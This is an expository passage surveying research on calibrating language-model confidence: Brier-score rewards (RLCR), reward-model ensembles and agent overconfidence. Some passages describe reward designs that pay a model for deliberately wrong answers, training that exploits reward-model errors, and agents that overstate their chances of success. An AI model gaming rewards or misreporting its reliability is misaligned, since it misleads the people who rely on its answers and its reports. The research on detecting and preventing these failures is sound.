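Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier score to the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and earns

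$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is therefore highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. For an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, it is 0.36 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.20 at a confidence of 1. For an answer with a 30 per cent chance, it is at most 0.09, so the reward still favours answers that are more likely to be right.

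Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, given with 60 per cent confidence, earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The logarithmic rule has a similar problem even when combined with the reward for correctness. The same honest answer earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so the model does better by being wrong on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65 per cent. Combining the Brier penalty with the reward for correctness avoids this because the penalty can never exceed the reward.

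Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table compares their method, RLCR, with ordinary training on correctness and with a second network that learns to predict whether the ordinary model's answers are right.

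| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Area under ROC | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets | Area under ROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with second network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
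| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The second row is consistent with a model that always claims to be certain. Such a model's calibration error equals its error rate, which is 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other datasets. Ordinary training lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA only because the model answered more questions correctly. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error rose. An area of 0.50 also means that the stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and rescaling it cannot fix this.

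RLCR was much better calibrated, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without this analysis had an error of 0.09 and wrote less than half as much text.

On mathematics, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The second network achieved the same error and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A short round of fine-tuning on worked examples of uncertainty analysis improved RLCR's calibration further but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent. Even the best RLCR result on unfamiliar datasets had a large calibration error, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

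### How these rewards can fail

Too large a Brier penalty can reward a model for answering hard questions wrongly. Suppose a developer triples the penalty to get better calibration. An honest answer then earns $p-3p(1-p)$, which is negative when $p$ is below two-thirds, while a wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero. The model should still answer easy questions correctly, but it earns more on hard ones by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that poorly designed rewards reduced accuracy on practical datasets mainly on harder questions, a loss that average accuracy could partly hide.

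Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, confirm that rewards for correctness make models overconfident in wrong answers. They also derive a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and for calibration. This conflict is compatible with the formula above, because the formula describes the best answer and confidence, while the gradients describe how training reaches them when the same weights produce both. Their method separates the two objectives. On mathematics and programming, they report accuracy similar to that of ordinary training and the best calibration of the methods they compared.

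Limited exploration is another obstacle. A model that almost always states a confidence near 100 per cent will rarely try 40 per cent during training, so the reward can seldom reinforce that choice. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem and addresses it by fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning to use a wide range of confidences, with targets taken from the model's own repeated attempts. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. Like a random prior in an exploring agent, the fine-tuning supplies variety that the reward alone would not produce.

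### Uncertainty about the reward

A reward model can be wrong too, and training can exploit its errors much as an agent exploits errors in its dynamics model. Researchers have tried the same remedy, an ensemble of reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three ways to combine the members' scores: take the mean, take the lowest, or lower the reward where the members disagree.

Suppose five reward models give a plain, correct answer scores of 6, 6, 5, 6 and 7, and a long, padded one 9, 9, 8, 3 and 9. The padded answer has the higher mean, 7.6 against 6, but the lower minimum, 3 against 5. Training on the minimum therefore favours the correct answer. If the fourth model also gave the padded answer 9, that answer would score higher on both measures, and its five scores would hardly differ.

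Experiments have found both outcomes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports the favourable one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) also found that ensembles did better than single reward models, but some forms of exploitation remained because every member made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed from pre-training onwards generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

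Agreement among ensemble members can therefore be misleading. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving trained language reward models on resampled data. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and using it to choose new training examples worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the members all starting from the same language model. A shared origin can make the members' errors correlated, which makes averaging less effective. If each member's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are independent, the average of five has a standard deviation of 0.45. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, this rises to 0.92, and averaging a thousand members would only reduce it to 0.89.

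Pre-training five ensemble members separately would require running the most compute-intensive stage of training five times. Designs that need less compute put several output layers on one shared network, as Bootstrapped DQN does, or give each member a small set of extra weights, a technique called LoRA. In a comparison cited in *UMM-RM*, LoRA ensembles were more effective against exploitation than separate output layers. But members that share a pre-trained network are likely to share its mistakes, which reduces the independence that makes an ensemble useful.

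### Different words, same meaning

Uncertainty is harder to measure from a model's text than from numbers or class labels, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and writes "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "Paris, France" twice and "Lyon" once. The entropy is 1.28 if each wording counts as a different answer, but 0.33 if the nine answers that mean Paris are grouped together. Kuhn and colleagues introduced this second measure, semantic entropy, in 2023.

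*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that pre-trained models, even those with a billion weights or fewer, are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers when they answer without reasoning first. But repeated answers from one model vary because the program picks words at random while the weights stay fixed, so they can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. An ensemble can reveal such an error if its members differ on that point.

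### Do agents know when they will fail?

Language models now work as agents that search the web or edit programs over many steps. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models estimate their chance of success after every step of software repair tasks. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement to work through problems at length, predicted their success no better than other models, and sometimes worse. This is only indirect evidence about reinforcement, since the models differ in many other ways.

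Overconfidence also led to poor decisions. In another test, a model could accept or decline programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. With perfect foresight, it would have earned 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and earned about nothing, even after seeing its earlier failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half and made a profit, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, so the poor decisions came mainly from inaccurate estimates.

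Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three leading models of late 2025 on 100 harder software tasks. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work began and again after reading the finished code. In a variant of the second test, the researchers told this copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

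| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Reading the finished code did not help the models tell good work from bad. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.51 and 0.58, slightly lower than before the work began, though with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance. Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad work equally. A standard statistical correction cut that model's calibration error much further, from 0.42 to 0.01. But because the model could barely tell good work from bad, the corrected estimates must be close to 35 per cent for most tasks, so a reviewer couldn't use them to decide which code to check.

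Even if an agent's confidence in each step is calibrated, it doesn't determine the chance that the whole task succeeds. Suppose an agent correctly gives each of ten steps a 90 per cent chance of success. If failures are independent, all ten steps succeed 35 per cent of the time. If the steps all succeed or all fail together, because they depend on the same early reading of the task, the figure is 90 per cent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make this point with a different counterexample and show on real tasks that errors at different steps are related. In their tests of four models, stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all stages of a task also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages.

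The most favourable result comes from web research. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer difficult questions with up to 80 searches and page visits, stating a confidence at each step. The confidence stated at the last step had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.85, far above the results for finished code. The difference between the tasks may explain much of this gap, because an agent that finds a page matching every clue has strong evidence that its answer is right, while code can look correct and still fail a hidden test. The last stated confidence also usually did better than comparing the answers from eight separate runs, which takes eight times the computation.

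Halfway through the task, no measure that Li and colleagues tested exceeded 0.60, and combining several didn't help. They attribute this largely to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, agents did so at least once in 87 per cent of runs, and confidence in a line of search that the agent later abandons is a poor guide to the final answer. Restarting runs that ended with low confidence worked better than intervening midway. That is a reasonable policy for research, where a failed search wastes only time and money, but an agent that can delete files or make payments may do damage before its confidence becomes informative.
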